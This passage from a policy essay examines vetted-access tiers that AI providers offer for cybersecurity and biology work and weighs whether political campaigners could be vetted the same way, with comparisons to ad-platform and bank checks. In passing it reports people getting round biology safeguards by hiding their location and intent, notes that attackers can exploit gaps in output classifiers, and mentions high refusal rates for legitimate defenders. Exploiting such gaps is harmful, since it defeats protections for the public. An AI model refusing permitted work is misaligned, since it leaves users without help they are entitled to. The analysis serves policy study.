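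Figures on appeals would help, but they give only a minimum for the number of wrongful bans. If a provider bans 1,000 accounts for political deception and restores 20 of them on appeal, it has wrongly banned at least 2%. If only one in ten wrongly banned users appeals, and all of those succeed, the true figure is 200 accounts, or 20%. Small political groups may be among the least likely to appeal, because an appeal takes time they need for the campaign and may require them to tell a foreign company who they are and whom they are investigating.

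## How does vetted access work in cybersecurity and biology?

Under vetted access, a provider sorts customers into tiers with different capabilities or safeguards, and the higher tiers require proof of identity, affiliation or purpose. In cybersecurity and biology, providers now ask customers in advance who they are and what they are working on, and those with good enough answers get a model that refuses less. An anti-corruption group may have to give the same information when it appeals against a ban.

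Shevlane wrote in 2022 that a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients can either remove medical text from the training data or vet users and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis. By May 2025, Anthropic was vetting some users by hand before exempting them from the classifiers that restricted its models' output.

Cybersecurity also has grey-zone requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer trying to fix the flaws or someone trying to exploit them. OpenAI launched its trusted access programme in February 2026 because restrictions meant to stop attackers had also hindered legitimate work.

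### From application to withdrawal

Suppose a six-person firm does penetration testing for hospitals, breaking into their networks with permission to test them. It wants Claude to write exploits, code that uses a software flaw to get into a system. Claude's ordinary safeguards block this, so the firm applies to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

The firm and the employee who applies go through Anthropic's identity checks, and the firm describes its work. A better-known firm could cite an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a software flaw. A small firm without these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past year. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot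 usually isn't enough.

Anyone can claim in a prompt to be a penetration tester, but it is much harder to produce a year-old company and two certified employees. A patient criminal could still buy such a company and hire certified staff.

The firm must also attest that it protects its accounts from unauthorised use, with measures such as background checks and phishing-resistant logins. The hacktivist who broke into European political organisations spent a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Even the programme's lowest tier now limits such keys to seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer allow long-lived keys. A seven-day limit wouldn't have prevented the thefts, but each stolen key would have stopped working within a week.

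Anthropic aims to decide on an application like this one within two weeks, though high demand is causing delays. If the firm already qualifies for a lower tier, it gets that tier while it waits. After approval, an administrator has to switch on the new safeguards for a particular workspace and add the testers named in the application. The firm may then use Claude only on its own systems. Testing a hospital's network requires a second approval, which takes about a week. The hospital may receive finished reports but may not prompt the model itself.

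Once the firm is using the model, Anthropic keeps the firm's data, and people may review whatever the automated systems flag. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules. Rejected applicants keep access to the ordinary models and can reapply after seven days.

An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that Anthropic may turn down organisations whose main business isn't defence or whose identity it can't confirm. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over access, and is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Asking whom the work is for is a sensible response to front organisations, and ordinary sign-up checks seldom include this question. But a front that hides its sponsor from the public will presumably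 also omit it from its application.

OpenAI has a similar procedure for its programme, now called Daybreak. OpenAI asks applicants for identification and a professional use case (*Request Daybreak Access*). According to its help page, the company weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Approval applies to a named workspace or project, and customers may not pass access on to their own clients.

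### What each tier unlocks

OpenAI started with identity checks for individuals and an invitation-only scheme for teams that needed more permissive models. In April it added more tiers and a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests and can analyse compiled software without the source code (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how its models handle the same work at three levels of access. When a user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw, the standard GPT-5.5 refused or the system blocked the chat, with a message inviting the user to apply for the programme. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and tried it on a demonstration server it had built, but would not run it against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for specialised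 work, prepared an attack on the live address and tested it on a local copy.

In August, OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic moved from a single level of access to three tiers in October. The table shows both companies' tiers as of late 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals in defensive work, on some models |
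| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests and exploit development |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |

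Both companies let individuals into the lowest tier only, though OpenAI has made some exceptions. Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense Access, includes its newest models, so an independent researcher can use Claude Mythos 5.2 with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's lowest tier, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older models, but the company's latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red.

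The difference between Blue and Red is very large for the riskiest work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. Blue is meant for routine defence, so this test of more advanced requests doesn't show how useful it is. But because Red allows so much more of the riskiest work, its checks matter far more than Blue's.

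Anthropic prohibits some activities at every level of access: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. The last ban does not cover people who hide their intent. The programme applies only to cybersecurity, so an approved penetration tester faces the same biology safeguards as everyone else.

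OpenAI's rules prohibit breaking into systems without authorisation, but at the highest tier this depends more on users' conduct than on enforcement by the model. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write a tool that gets past the prompts protecting a Mac's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. Such a tool is useful to investigators and testers, but also to someone stealing accounts. The model has no way to check whose Mac the tool will run on, so OpenAI has to rely on vetting and later monitoring.

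Because these programmes rely on monitoring, they set conditions on data retention. Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in its programme, except organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, which may use the programme internally without retention. Customers approved for Daybreak must arrange zero data retention separately. In April, OpenAI said that permissive models might come with limits on such "no-visibility" uses, particularly on third-party platforms, where it may know less about the user and their purpose.

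AI developers can also share some of the benefits without vetting every beneficiary. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can steer the model. The risk is much lower if the user can only press a button and receive a suggested patch. Anthropic's scanning product works this way, and partners are building Mythos 5 into theirs. Such products help a hospital that wants its software fixed, but not the six-person firm, which needs to direct the attack.

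### Biology

Anthropic uses the same approach in the life sciences but has published fewer details about it. *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, introduced two versions of one model. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, but its safeguards routed questions about life-science research and development to Anthropic's Opus models. Mythos 5.1 was identical except for its more permissive safeguards, and only approved customers could use it.

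Scientists get vetted access through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. By September the first participants had enrolled, and Anthropic planned to open the programme to the wider life-science community. At the time, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Approved scientists get safeguards designed for professional research, while the safeguards in other fields stay in place. Anthropic hasn't published a list of required documents like the one for penetration testers, so an outsider can't tell what a small laboratory would have to prove.

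OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is narrower than its cybersecurity scheme. It admits select institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI. They apply through their account representative, so an independent biologist has no obvious way to get access. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety, security and intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block anything associated with weapons.

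Proof that someone is a real scientist may not do much to settle whether they should have access. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes researchers who concealed their location and the purpose of their work. One reportedly connected from an unsupported region through computers in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Other requests came through a platform whose users included virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. These people evaded the ordinary controls and were not approved users abusing a vetted tier, but some of them might have had genuine credentials.

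### Matching credentials to outputs

The existing programmes loosen safeguards for a whole field at once. Wybitul proposes that a provider instead sort its model's outputs into categories by subject and risk, and set the credential required for each. In his example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The system would refuse to answer questions about those proteins from a user without the certificate, and would tell the user which credential is needed. When the category is less certain, the system might answer but keep more detailed logs.

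Such a system has to recognise the category while the model is writing. Wybitul considers three ways to do this:

- The provider could train separate models, some of which lack the restricted knowledge. This is hard to get around but would mean maintaining dozens of models.
- It could use classifiers like those that providers already run. They are quick to deploy, but they are sometimes less capable than the model they check, and an attacker can exploit the difference.
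- It could store each category of knowledge in its own small module inside the model. Activating the module would trigger a check of the user's credentials. An attacker who kept the module inactive would avoid the check but also lose the knowledge. Nobody has yet shown that this works.

Wybitul argues that if a provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, honest users can only gain, because they can ignore the offer and be no worse off. That holds as long as the provider would have refused just as much without the scheme. But a company that can send professionals to a verification page may block everyone else more readily. OpenAI introduced its programme alongside stronger baseline safeguards and warned that these might affect legitimate developers. Anthropic has moved in the other direction in at least one respect, since Fable 5.1 lets unverified users search for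 software flaws, though not write exploits for those flaws.

Requiring verification for answers that people can already get is harder to justify. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring it for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The burden would fall mainly on biologists, for whom the share would be far higher, but each would have to verify only once. Wybitul puts the price of an ordinary identity check at under $2. Specialised certificates are a bigger obstacle because some countries don't issue them, so he suggests manual approval for researchers who can't obtain one.

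For some biological tools, it may be impossible to tell dangerous outputs from safe ones. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, point out that software can compare a newly designed protein with known pathogens but can't reliably tell whether a novel one is dangerous. They therefore put more weight on checking the user, modeled on the know-your-customer rules that require banks to check clients' identities and monitor their transactions.

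Under one proposal, a researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms the person's identity and role and vouches for the project. The AI provider decides which institutions to trust, with stricter requirements for more dangerous tools. Independent researchers can ask an institution to sponsor them. If an institution keeps vouching for people who misuse the tool, all its researchers may lose access.

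The provider then compares what researchers do with what they said they would do. If someone working on influenza vaccines generates sequences that resemble viral proteins, a reviewer can see the reason and let the work continue. If someone who claimed to study mitochondrial genomes generated the same sequences, the reviewer would investigate more closely.

Feldman and colleagues also want providers to share lists of the people and institutions they have excluded, so that a banned user can't move to a competitor. If one provider excluded an innocent researcher by mistake, others could exclude them too because of the shared list. The proposal requires a human to review each case before anyone loses access, but the reviewer could still decide wrongly if the evidence is poor.

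*BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, combines the two approaches. It recommends that developers remove the most dangerous material from training data, have models withhold it from almost everyone, and let verified scientists under institutional oversight access a second class of material. It also lists practical problems: people share credentials, impostors fake them, institutions supervise unevenly, and an identity check doesn't reveal intent. It found that, as of July 2026, nobody had systematically deployed user verification for AI biosecurity.

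Google DeepMind treats access restrictions as one safeguard among several in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The restrictions it discusses include policies on permitted uses, statements of intended use and know-your-customer checks. The paper also assumes that AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with computing power and research effort. This would give developers time to prepare controls, such as better detection of misuse as models get better at hacking. OpenAI's succession of access tiers fits that pattern, although its models gained new abilities every couple of months and the rules had to change almost as often.

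Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would restrict access to entire systems. The first tier is for education, and people could use its deliberately limited models anonymously. The second is for research and development, with identity checks that get stricter as capability rises. The third is for frontier models, which only vetted organisations could use, and only for approved purposes. Toh and Jain would score each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it serves, and its purpose and safety record, and assign it to the highest tier that any of these scores indicates. Regulators or independent bodies, not developers, would run the scheme.

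This is simpler than sorting outputs, but it would affect many more people. A hospital that wanted a frontier model to summarise meeting notes would need vetting, even though the notes are harmless. Toh and Jain accept that tiers would not eliminate misuse, but they want to preserve the control that developers lose with open-weight models.

Designers of any such scheme also have to decide which honest users to prioritise. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders better access than attackers, sets out three approaches: promoting access, managing it and denying it by default. Its types of defender include important organisations with immature security, which could include a rural water company. Such a company may need the help more than a large bank does, but it will find it harder to show that it has strong logins and a mature security programme.

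### What the companies have published about results

In April 2026, OpenAI said it intended to expand its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies that had signed up, eight of them banks or other financial firms. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many applicants it has accepted and rejected, so outsiders cannot tell whether the vetting is strict.

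Anthropic publishes target waiting times, but not actual ones. Its target for Defense Access is two days. Specialized Access has no target, because Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth with the US government. The delays in the Red Team tier suggest that checking employers and past work is difficult to scale, even in a profession with many certifications.

There is little evidence about wrongful rejections. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user describes completing an identity check run by Persona, an outside service, and then being turned away. OpenAI replied that it couldn't verify the user's identity or that the account was ineligible, without specifying which. The user had saved technical records in which OpenAI's system listed the account as eligible beforehand. This single complaint shows that the process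 can fail without a useful explanation, but not how often that happens.

Frontier models refused defenders' requests often enough to influence the design of the programmes. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates. Approval reduces refusals but does not eliminate them. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to vetted defenders, completed just 57.3% of the advanced requests in the August test, and Anthropic warns approved customers that its systems may still block permitted work.

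Neither company has published figures on misuse by approved users. OpenAI says its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside its other safeguards. Other safeguards are needed because vetting can be very accurate for each person and still let somebody through, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. If Anthropic approved 100 organisations for Red Team Access and each filled its 75 places, 7,500 people would have access. If one in 5,000 of them misused it or lost control of an account in a given year, there would be a 78% chance of at least one such case that year.

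Outside evaluators have focused on the models. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute so they could test its abilities and safeguards. No published study tests the admissions process. Researchers could test it by submitting applications from invented companies, with the provider's consent, and counting the approvals. Until someone does, the claim that vetting keeps attackers out of these programmes depends on how hard the documents are to fake.

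### Why vetting is feasible here

Much of the system for checking applicants existed before AI companies needed it. Security testers earn certificates, public registries credit people who discover flaws, and industry bodies accredit testing firms. Many research institutions have biosafety committees and ethics boards. An AI company can confirm a certificate with its issuer, which is much easier than judging whether the applicant is honest.

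Employers can supervise staff and have a reputation to lose, so their involvement provides assurance that a certificate alone doesn't. This works best in biology because, as Feldman and colleagues point out, someone who designs a protein usually needs a laboratory, and therefore an institution, to make any use of it. A hacker needs only a computer, and many good security researchers work alone. Both companies have compromised by admitting individuals but reserving the more dangerous capabilities for organisations.

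Vetted access is also easier when the provider can separate dangerous outputs from most of what people ask for. It can withhold exploits and still help with nearly all programming, or restrict pathogen research and still answer questions about a child's fever. The separation isn't perfect, since vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge as someone making a weapon. But if the sensitive outputs were ordinary emails, the provider would have to vet almost everyone.

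Finally, people largely agree on what counts as harm. Very few would defend releasing a dangerous pathogen or shutting down a hospital's computers for ransom. In cybersecurity, the owner's consent usually settles whether a break-in is legitimate, and a tester can get that consent in writing. People agree least when governments are involved, because a military hacking unit may be acting lawfully at home while the country it targets considers it criminal. Anthropic's caution about military and intelligence customers reflects that difficulty, but Anthropic and one of the governments concerned jointly decide who qualifies for its highest tier.

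## Could political users be vetted in the same way?

A penetration tester can send Anthropic a certificate and get a model that refuses less, but a voting-rights group has no similar programme to apply to. Anthropic's usage policy lists verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences but none for politics. OpenAI gives US voting-system makers and state election authorities free access to its cyber-defence models, but only to look for security weaknesses. Its limits on campaigning apply to all users, so a group can't escape them by proving who it is. Tech Policy Press compared the large providers' plans for the 2026 midterms and reported no vetted tier for campaigners.

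Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for vetting political users. Wybitul develops his access controls for pathogen biology, and Toh and Jain name defence, aviation, finance and critical infrastructure as uses for their top tier. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes identity checks on customers who rent computing power, which wouldn't affect a marketing firm that buys finished text. The closest is a single line in *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers* (2024) by CDT, a digital-rights group in Washington. It asks developers for "actor-level enforcement" of their election rules, which presumably means penalising the customer as well as blocking the request. Such penalties would apply only after a violation, so they wouldn't screen customers in advance.

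One reason for the gap may be that a political tier would often give vetted users nothing new. OpenAI could let a vetted group create the mass texts that it forbids everyone else, but Anthropic already allows honest mass texts, so a vetted tier there would mostly require the group to pass a check for something it can already do.

Anthropic also hasn't treated persuasion the way it treats the most dangerous capabilities. In a version of its safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but said the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments.

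### Where politics differs from biology

Vetting is feasible in cybersecurity and biology partly because other institutions already certify people. In politics, election authorities list candidates, charity regulators list charities and company registers list firms, but none of these bodies certifies that someone is honest or a reformer. Informal groups, such as twelve neighbours trying to keep a clinic open, may not be on any register.

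Campaign Verify, an American non-profit service, confirms the identity of campaigns, parties and political action committees. It works with the company that registers senders of bulk texts for the major phone carriers. According to Prompt's *What is Campaign Verify?*, applicants must be registered with a federal, state, local or tribal election authority. Groups in the tax categories 501(c)(3), which covers charities, and 501(c)(4), which covers many advocacy organisations, are not eligible. These rules are sensible for a service meant to confirm who is running for office, but an AI company that used the same test would admit nearly every politician and exclude most of the groups that investigate them.

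An employer's endorsement is also less reliable in politics, because the employer may benefit from the misuse. A party may win seats if the consultancy it vouches for invents supporters, whereas a university gains nothing if a biologist it vouches for makes a weapon.

The target's consent is also a poor test for vetting political users. A hospital can authorise a test of its network, but a procurement officer won't agree to an investigation by an anti-corruption group, and a government won't consent to a campaign to vote it out. Asking an outside authority doesn't help much, because one government may call an exile group extremist while a neighbouring country gives its members asylum. If the provider requires users to be in good standing with their home government, that government can block its opponents' access.

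The last difficulty is that persuasive writing, unlike most pathogen research, can't be separated from everything else people ask for. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a critique of how researchers measure attacks on AI models, re-examined test prompts that an earlier study had filed under forbidden political activities. One was a request for persuasive scripts for calling constituents. The critique rates it as borderline under OpenAI's policy, and the model answered with a bare template in which the candidate gives a name and an office and asks what is on the voter's mind. Complying with a request about how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages would be a clear violation. If specialists disagree about a phone script, a classifier that decides which writing needs a credential will make many mistakes.

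### Five applicants

Suppose a provider sets up three tiers anyway. In the open tier, anyone with an account can write speeches, letters and posts a few at a time. Users who show a photo ID can produce up to 1,000 political messages a month. Verified organisations can automate an unlimited number of messages and run a chatbot that canvasses voters. To qualify, an organisation needs a registration at least a year old, a named person who takes responsibility, public information about its work, and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic asks a small penetration-testing firm for roughly the same documents. The rules ban fake personas in every tier.

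Five applicants come forward, and the table includes what each one really does, which the provider doesn't know.

| Applicant | What it does | Highest tier it reaches | Right result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered anti-corruption charity | Publishes findings and writes to voters under its own name | Organisation-verified | Yes |
| Ruling party's consultancy | Writes the party's messages and secretly runs "local news" pages | Organisation-verified | No, it should fail |
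| Exile opposition group | Campaigns openly from abroad | Identity-verified | No, it should get more |
| Dissident who must stay anonymous | Writes a newsletter under a pseudonym | Open | Yes, if the open tier is enough for the newsletter |
| Firm selling fake support | Invents residents for paying clients | Organisation-verified | No, it should fail |

The charity passes vetting because it has a registration number, annual accounts and published reports. It would have failed in its first year, however good its work was.

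The consultancy has the best paperwork of the five. It has a famous client, a lawyer who fills in the forms, and years of public work, all of it genuine. Its application doesn't mention the news pages, and the provider would learn about them only from the consultancy's later requests or from journalists.

The exile group registered in its host country eight months ago, after its founders fled, and can't supply a client reference. One of its officers is willing to show a passport, so it gets 1,000 messages a month for a diaspora of perhaps 200,000 people. The provider could waive the one-year rule for exiles, but then it would have to judge which exiles deserve a waiver. An organization's age isn't a good guide to its honesty either. The Iranian exile movement that used Claude to impersonate an activist had its own established media outlets and might well have passed the vetting.

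The effect on the dissident depends on what the provider leaves in the open tier. If the tier includes ordinary political writing, the dissident can produce the newsletter as before. If the provider demands identification for any political content, the dissident has to choose between using the model and staying safe. Even under the milder rule, the dissident would have trouble using the model to read a leaked archive of 50,000 documents, because that takes many automated requests. The provider would have to distinguish reading in bulk from publishing in bulk, which it can do only roughly.

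The fake-support firm passes vetting for the same reasons as the consultancy. The companies behind the Malaysian platform and the French network of invented newsrooms were real businesses with real services to describe.

Three wrong results in five is not an estimate of the error rate, because these are hard cases and most actual applicants would be ordinary parties, charities and agencies. But all three errors occurred because the documents show how established an applicant is, which isn't a reliable sign of honesty.

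The effect on a larger group depends on how many dishonest applicants there are. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 honest organisations and 20 fake-support firms apply, and 90% of the honest organisations and 70% of the firms have the right papers. The provider turns away 100 honest organisations and stops six firms, which is about 17 honest organisations for each firm stopped. The other 14 firms get verified accounts. Better questions might improve the ratio a little, though a dishonest firm can lie about who pays it.

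### Verified advertisers on Facebook

Social networks and search engines have vetted political advertisers for years. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) describes the system it has used since 2018. Advertisers who want to run ads about politics, elections or social issues must prove who they are and where they live. Their ads show who paid for them, and Meta keeps the ads in a public library with information about spending and targeting. Google's *Election advertising verification* describes a similar procedure for election ads and a public library of those that verified advertisers run.

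Besides checking the advertisers who came forward, Meta had the harder job of finding those who ran political ads without declaring them, and it did this badly. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, collected 33.8 million ads from the 215,030 pages that ran political ads between July 2020 and February 2021. Among ads that advertisers had not declared as political, Facebook correctly flagged about 32,000 within two weeks. It wrongly flagged about 40,000 others and missed about 117,000, so roughly 83% of these decisions were wrong.

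The number of wrongly flagged ads is an estimate extrapolated from a hand-labelled American sample, in which 55% of the flagged ads weren't political. The audit also leaves out ads that Facebook blocked before they ran, and it counts only cases in which Facebook flagged an ad or missed one from a clearly political page. Most political advertisers declared their ads voluntarily. Only 1.7% of political ads were violations that Facebook caught after the ads had started running, but those ads had been shown more than two billion times before Facebook took them down.

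Some of the mistakes were obvious. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes a Las Vegas Ford dealer's ad about new models and competitive pricing. Facebook missed 0.85% of ads from clearly political pages in the United States, but as many as 45% in other countries. In an earlier experiment that Le Pochat and colleagues cite, Facebook wrongly blocked 10 of 238 test ads, while Google blocked none.

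An AI provider with a political tier would have the same problem. The fake-support firm can avoid vetting without forging anything, by saying that it writes marketing copy and never applying for the political tier. The provider then has to recognise the firm's posts about the clinic as political. An ad at least appears in public with a page's name on it, whereas a provider sees drafts, many of which will never be published.

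### What happened when Meta and Google left the EU

New EU rules that took effect in October 2025 restrict the targeting of political ads and require platforms to label the ads, archive them and publish information about spending and targeting. Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply. Meta blamed "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. Google, which had announced its decision in November 2024, complained among other things that no reliable central database covers all the votes in the 27 member countries, Pulse-Z reports. The companies have an interest in blaming the law, but the complaint about the database is fair, and an AI provider with customers worldwide would need a much larger one.

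Meta's ban on political ads in Europe first affected advertisers that had cooperated with its certification process. According to CJR's *Meta’s Ban on Political Ads in Europe Unsettles Newsrooms* (2025), many European news outlets had spent months getting Meta's certification for political ads, assuming this would keep them within the law. When the ban began, Meta's system automatically filtered out certified accounts. La Croix, a French newspaper owned by a large publishing group that could appeal, gave up its certification and got its ads back. At XXI, a quarterly with a smaller owner, one flagged ad paralysed the whole account.

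Less open advertisers did better. Political Capital's *The Houdini Ads* (2025) found that most political ads in Hungary disappeared, but government messages and ads from government-organised proxies kept running. Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), which follows the campaign up to the April election, reports that one pro-government group launched 183 ads after the ban, spending at least about €200,000. Meta eventually classified 84% of them as political, but many had already reached large audiences, and the group resubmitted rejected ads with small changes. A Facebook profile created on 30 March 2026 under an invented name, with a photograph of a Russian businessman, ran at least 34 ads within days. By the time Meta had removed many of them, at least 6.8 million users had seen them.

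In another Hungarian case, somebody used a page called Kutyakalandok to promote small opposition parties against the main challenger in one constituency. The parties denied any connection. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* counted 121 ads from the page for five AI-generated videos. Meta classified them all as political and removed ads individually, but the page went on advertising. A document check on the sponsor might have helped.

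The best evidence for vetting comes from Cyprus, which elected a parliament in May 2026. Carolan (2026), in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*, reports that two researchers searched Meta's and Google's ad libraries for the names of parties and 753 candidates. Meta had let through at least 2,457 political ads despite its ban, and one candidate kept advertising after 19 violations. On Google, the researchers found one offending advertiser, with 15 ads. Meta asked buyers whether an ad was political and then judged the content, while Google verified the buyer's account. The researchers concluded that Google's identity checks "substantially constrained" political advertisers' entry.

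The contrast is large enough to take seriously, but the two companies differ in more than their checks. Campaigns may have preferred Facebook. The search also relied on the names of candidates and parties, so it would have missed an ad that attacked a policy without naming either. Liberties notes that Google's public library leaves out ads that broke the ban, which makes violations hard to count afterwards.

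Google's task was also easier than an AI provider's would be. Google wanted to keep out all political advertisers, many of whom were on an official list of candidates, while a political tier for AI would have to let honest political users in. Anonymous operators were harder to keep out than candidates. MedDMO's *Anonymous third-party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections* documents five operations with more than 450 ads between them, and some of these operations moved to replacement accounts after the platforms acted.

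### Charities and their banks

Banks have vetted customers for much longer. Their know-your-customer checks follow national laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, which are based on the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. A bank risks a fine and a scandal if it keeps a bad client, but loses little revenue if it drops a good client with a small account. Many banks have responded by avoiding whole classes of customers, which is known as de-risking.

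Charities are one such class. ECNL's *Unintended consequences of AML/CTF regulation* (2022) reports that banks treat non-profits as higher-risk despite scarce evidence for this. Banks raise an organisation's risk score if it works on "risky" issues or in "risky" countries, and each bank has its own method. An anti-corruption group in a hostile country could be scored as higher-risk on both counts. *Charity banking obstacles reach crisis point*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that some UK charities lost their accounts without warning and as a result missed grants or couldn't pay staff.

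How often this happens is less certain. In one survey of British Muslim charities, reported by Middle East Eye, 42% had lost their banking services completely and 68% had trouble opening accounts. Only 19 charities replied (Newsio's *Muslim charities still being debanked despite Farage furore*, 2025), so 42% is eight charities. Charities with problems may have been keener to answer, but most of those that replied feared being publicly associated with a closed account, and others may have stayed silent for that reason. In a much larger survey by the UK's Charity Commission, 18% of charities had difficulty opening an account and 15% struggled with the bank's identity requirements (ICAEW's *Banks step up for charities, CAF Bank chief urges*).

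Most of these problems are routine. In CFG's *Charity Banking Report* (2026), 53% of the 2,416 respondents, most of them from small youth groups, had difficulty changing their account's signatories. Standard checks fit badly because charities take many legal forms and not all of them have to register. Some new charities can't get a registration number without a bank account, or a bank account without a registration number. A reform group that applied to an AI provider in its first months might face the same problem. The share of respondents reporting trouble with signatories was down from 75% two years earlier, so banks can improve their procedures when customers and regulators press them.

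FATF began reviewing such side effects in 2021 and rewrote its rule on non-profits, Recommendation 8, in 2023. FATF's *Protecting non-profits from abuse for terrorist financing* (2023) says that misreadings of the old rule had led countries to take disproportionate measures, which sometimes kept organisations from continuing legitimate work. Under the new rule, countries must identify which non-profits fall within FATF's definition, assess the risk, and then act only in proportion to it. FATF expects only a small portion to be high-risk. In *FATF's Recommendation 8*, the British security think tank RUSI expects the change to help with de-risking but sees little reason to think it will do much for due process.

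An AI provider would have the same incentive as a bank to reject unusual customers, with less to restrain it. Suppose a reform group pays $20 a month for a model, and reviewing its papers properly takes an employee two hours at $50 an hour. The review would cost five months of the group's payments. The provider could save that money by rejecting the group without a review, and no body like FATF would examine its pattern of rejections.

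### A narrower scheme

A provider could avoid many of these errors by asking for verification only from customers whose automated requests exceed some volume, say 10,000 finished messages a month, whatever they write about. Then it wouldn't need a classifier to decide what is political, and a shop that sends 50,000 product descriptions would show the same company papers as a party that sends 50,000 emails. This approach resembles Google's account-level checks more than Meta's ad-by-ad ones, and the Cypriot results give some reason to prefer it.

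Such a check would make large customers accountable. Toh and Jain want every use of their top tier to be traceable to a responsible party, which would be a gain for political messages. At present, a banned operator can often return with a new email address. If each new account required a company with a year of history, the operator would have to buy or prepare replacement companies in advance, and a named director would have something to lose.

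Verification also gives the provider a written statement to compare with the user's later behaviour, as Feldman and colleagues propose for protein designers. This comparison is probably more useful than the entry check, since it can catch a firm whose documents were all in order.

But someone can run many fake personas from one account with an AI provider. The French agency ran all its invented newsrooms from a single Claude account, so it would have had to pass only one check and could still have invented as many reporters. Vetting by the AI company makes it harder to come back after a ban, but the social network would have to do the checking to make each fake persona harder to create.

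A volume limit is also easy to evade unless the provider links related accounts. If 300 invented residents each post five times a day, the firm needs 45,000 posts a month. It could spread these over five accounts of 9,000 each, and none would have to provide any documents. Volume doesn't track influence closely either. Iran's invented journalists would have stayed far below any sensible limit.

In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) shows that small models on ordinary hardware can produce consistent political personas. He concludes that defenders should look for campaigns and the infrastructure that coordinates them instead of restricting access to models. The personas' consistency can help investigators recognise them.

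### Small groups, anonymity and neutrality

Even the narrow scheme would burden small groups more than large ones. A party can give the forms to its compliance office, but in a group of four volunteers, somebody has to stop campaigning to find the certificate of registration. If approval takes the two weeks that Anthropic's target for penetration testers allows, a group that formed to fight a vote a month away will lose half its campaign. The provider could reduce this burden by granting provisional access while it checks, but the fake-support firm would get provisional access too.

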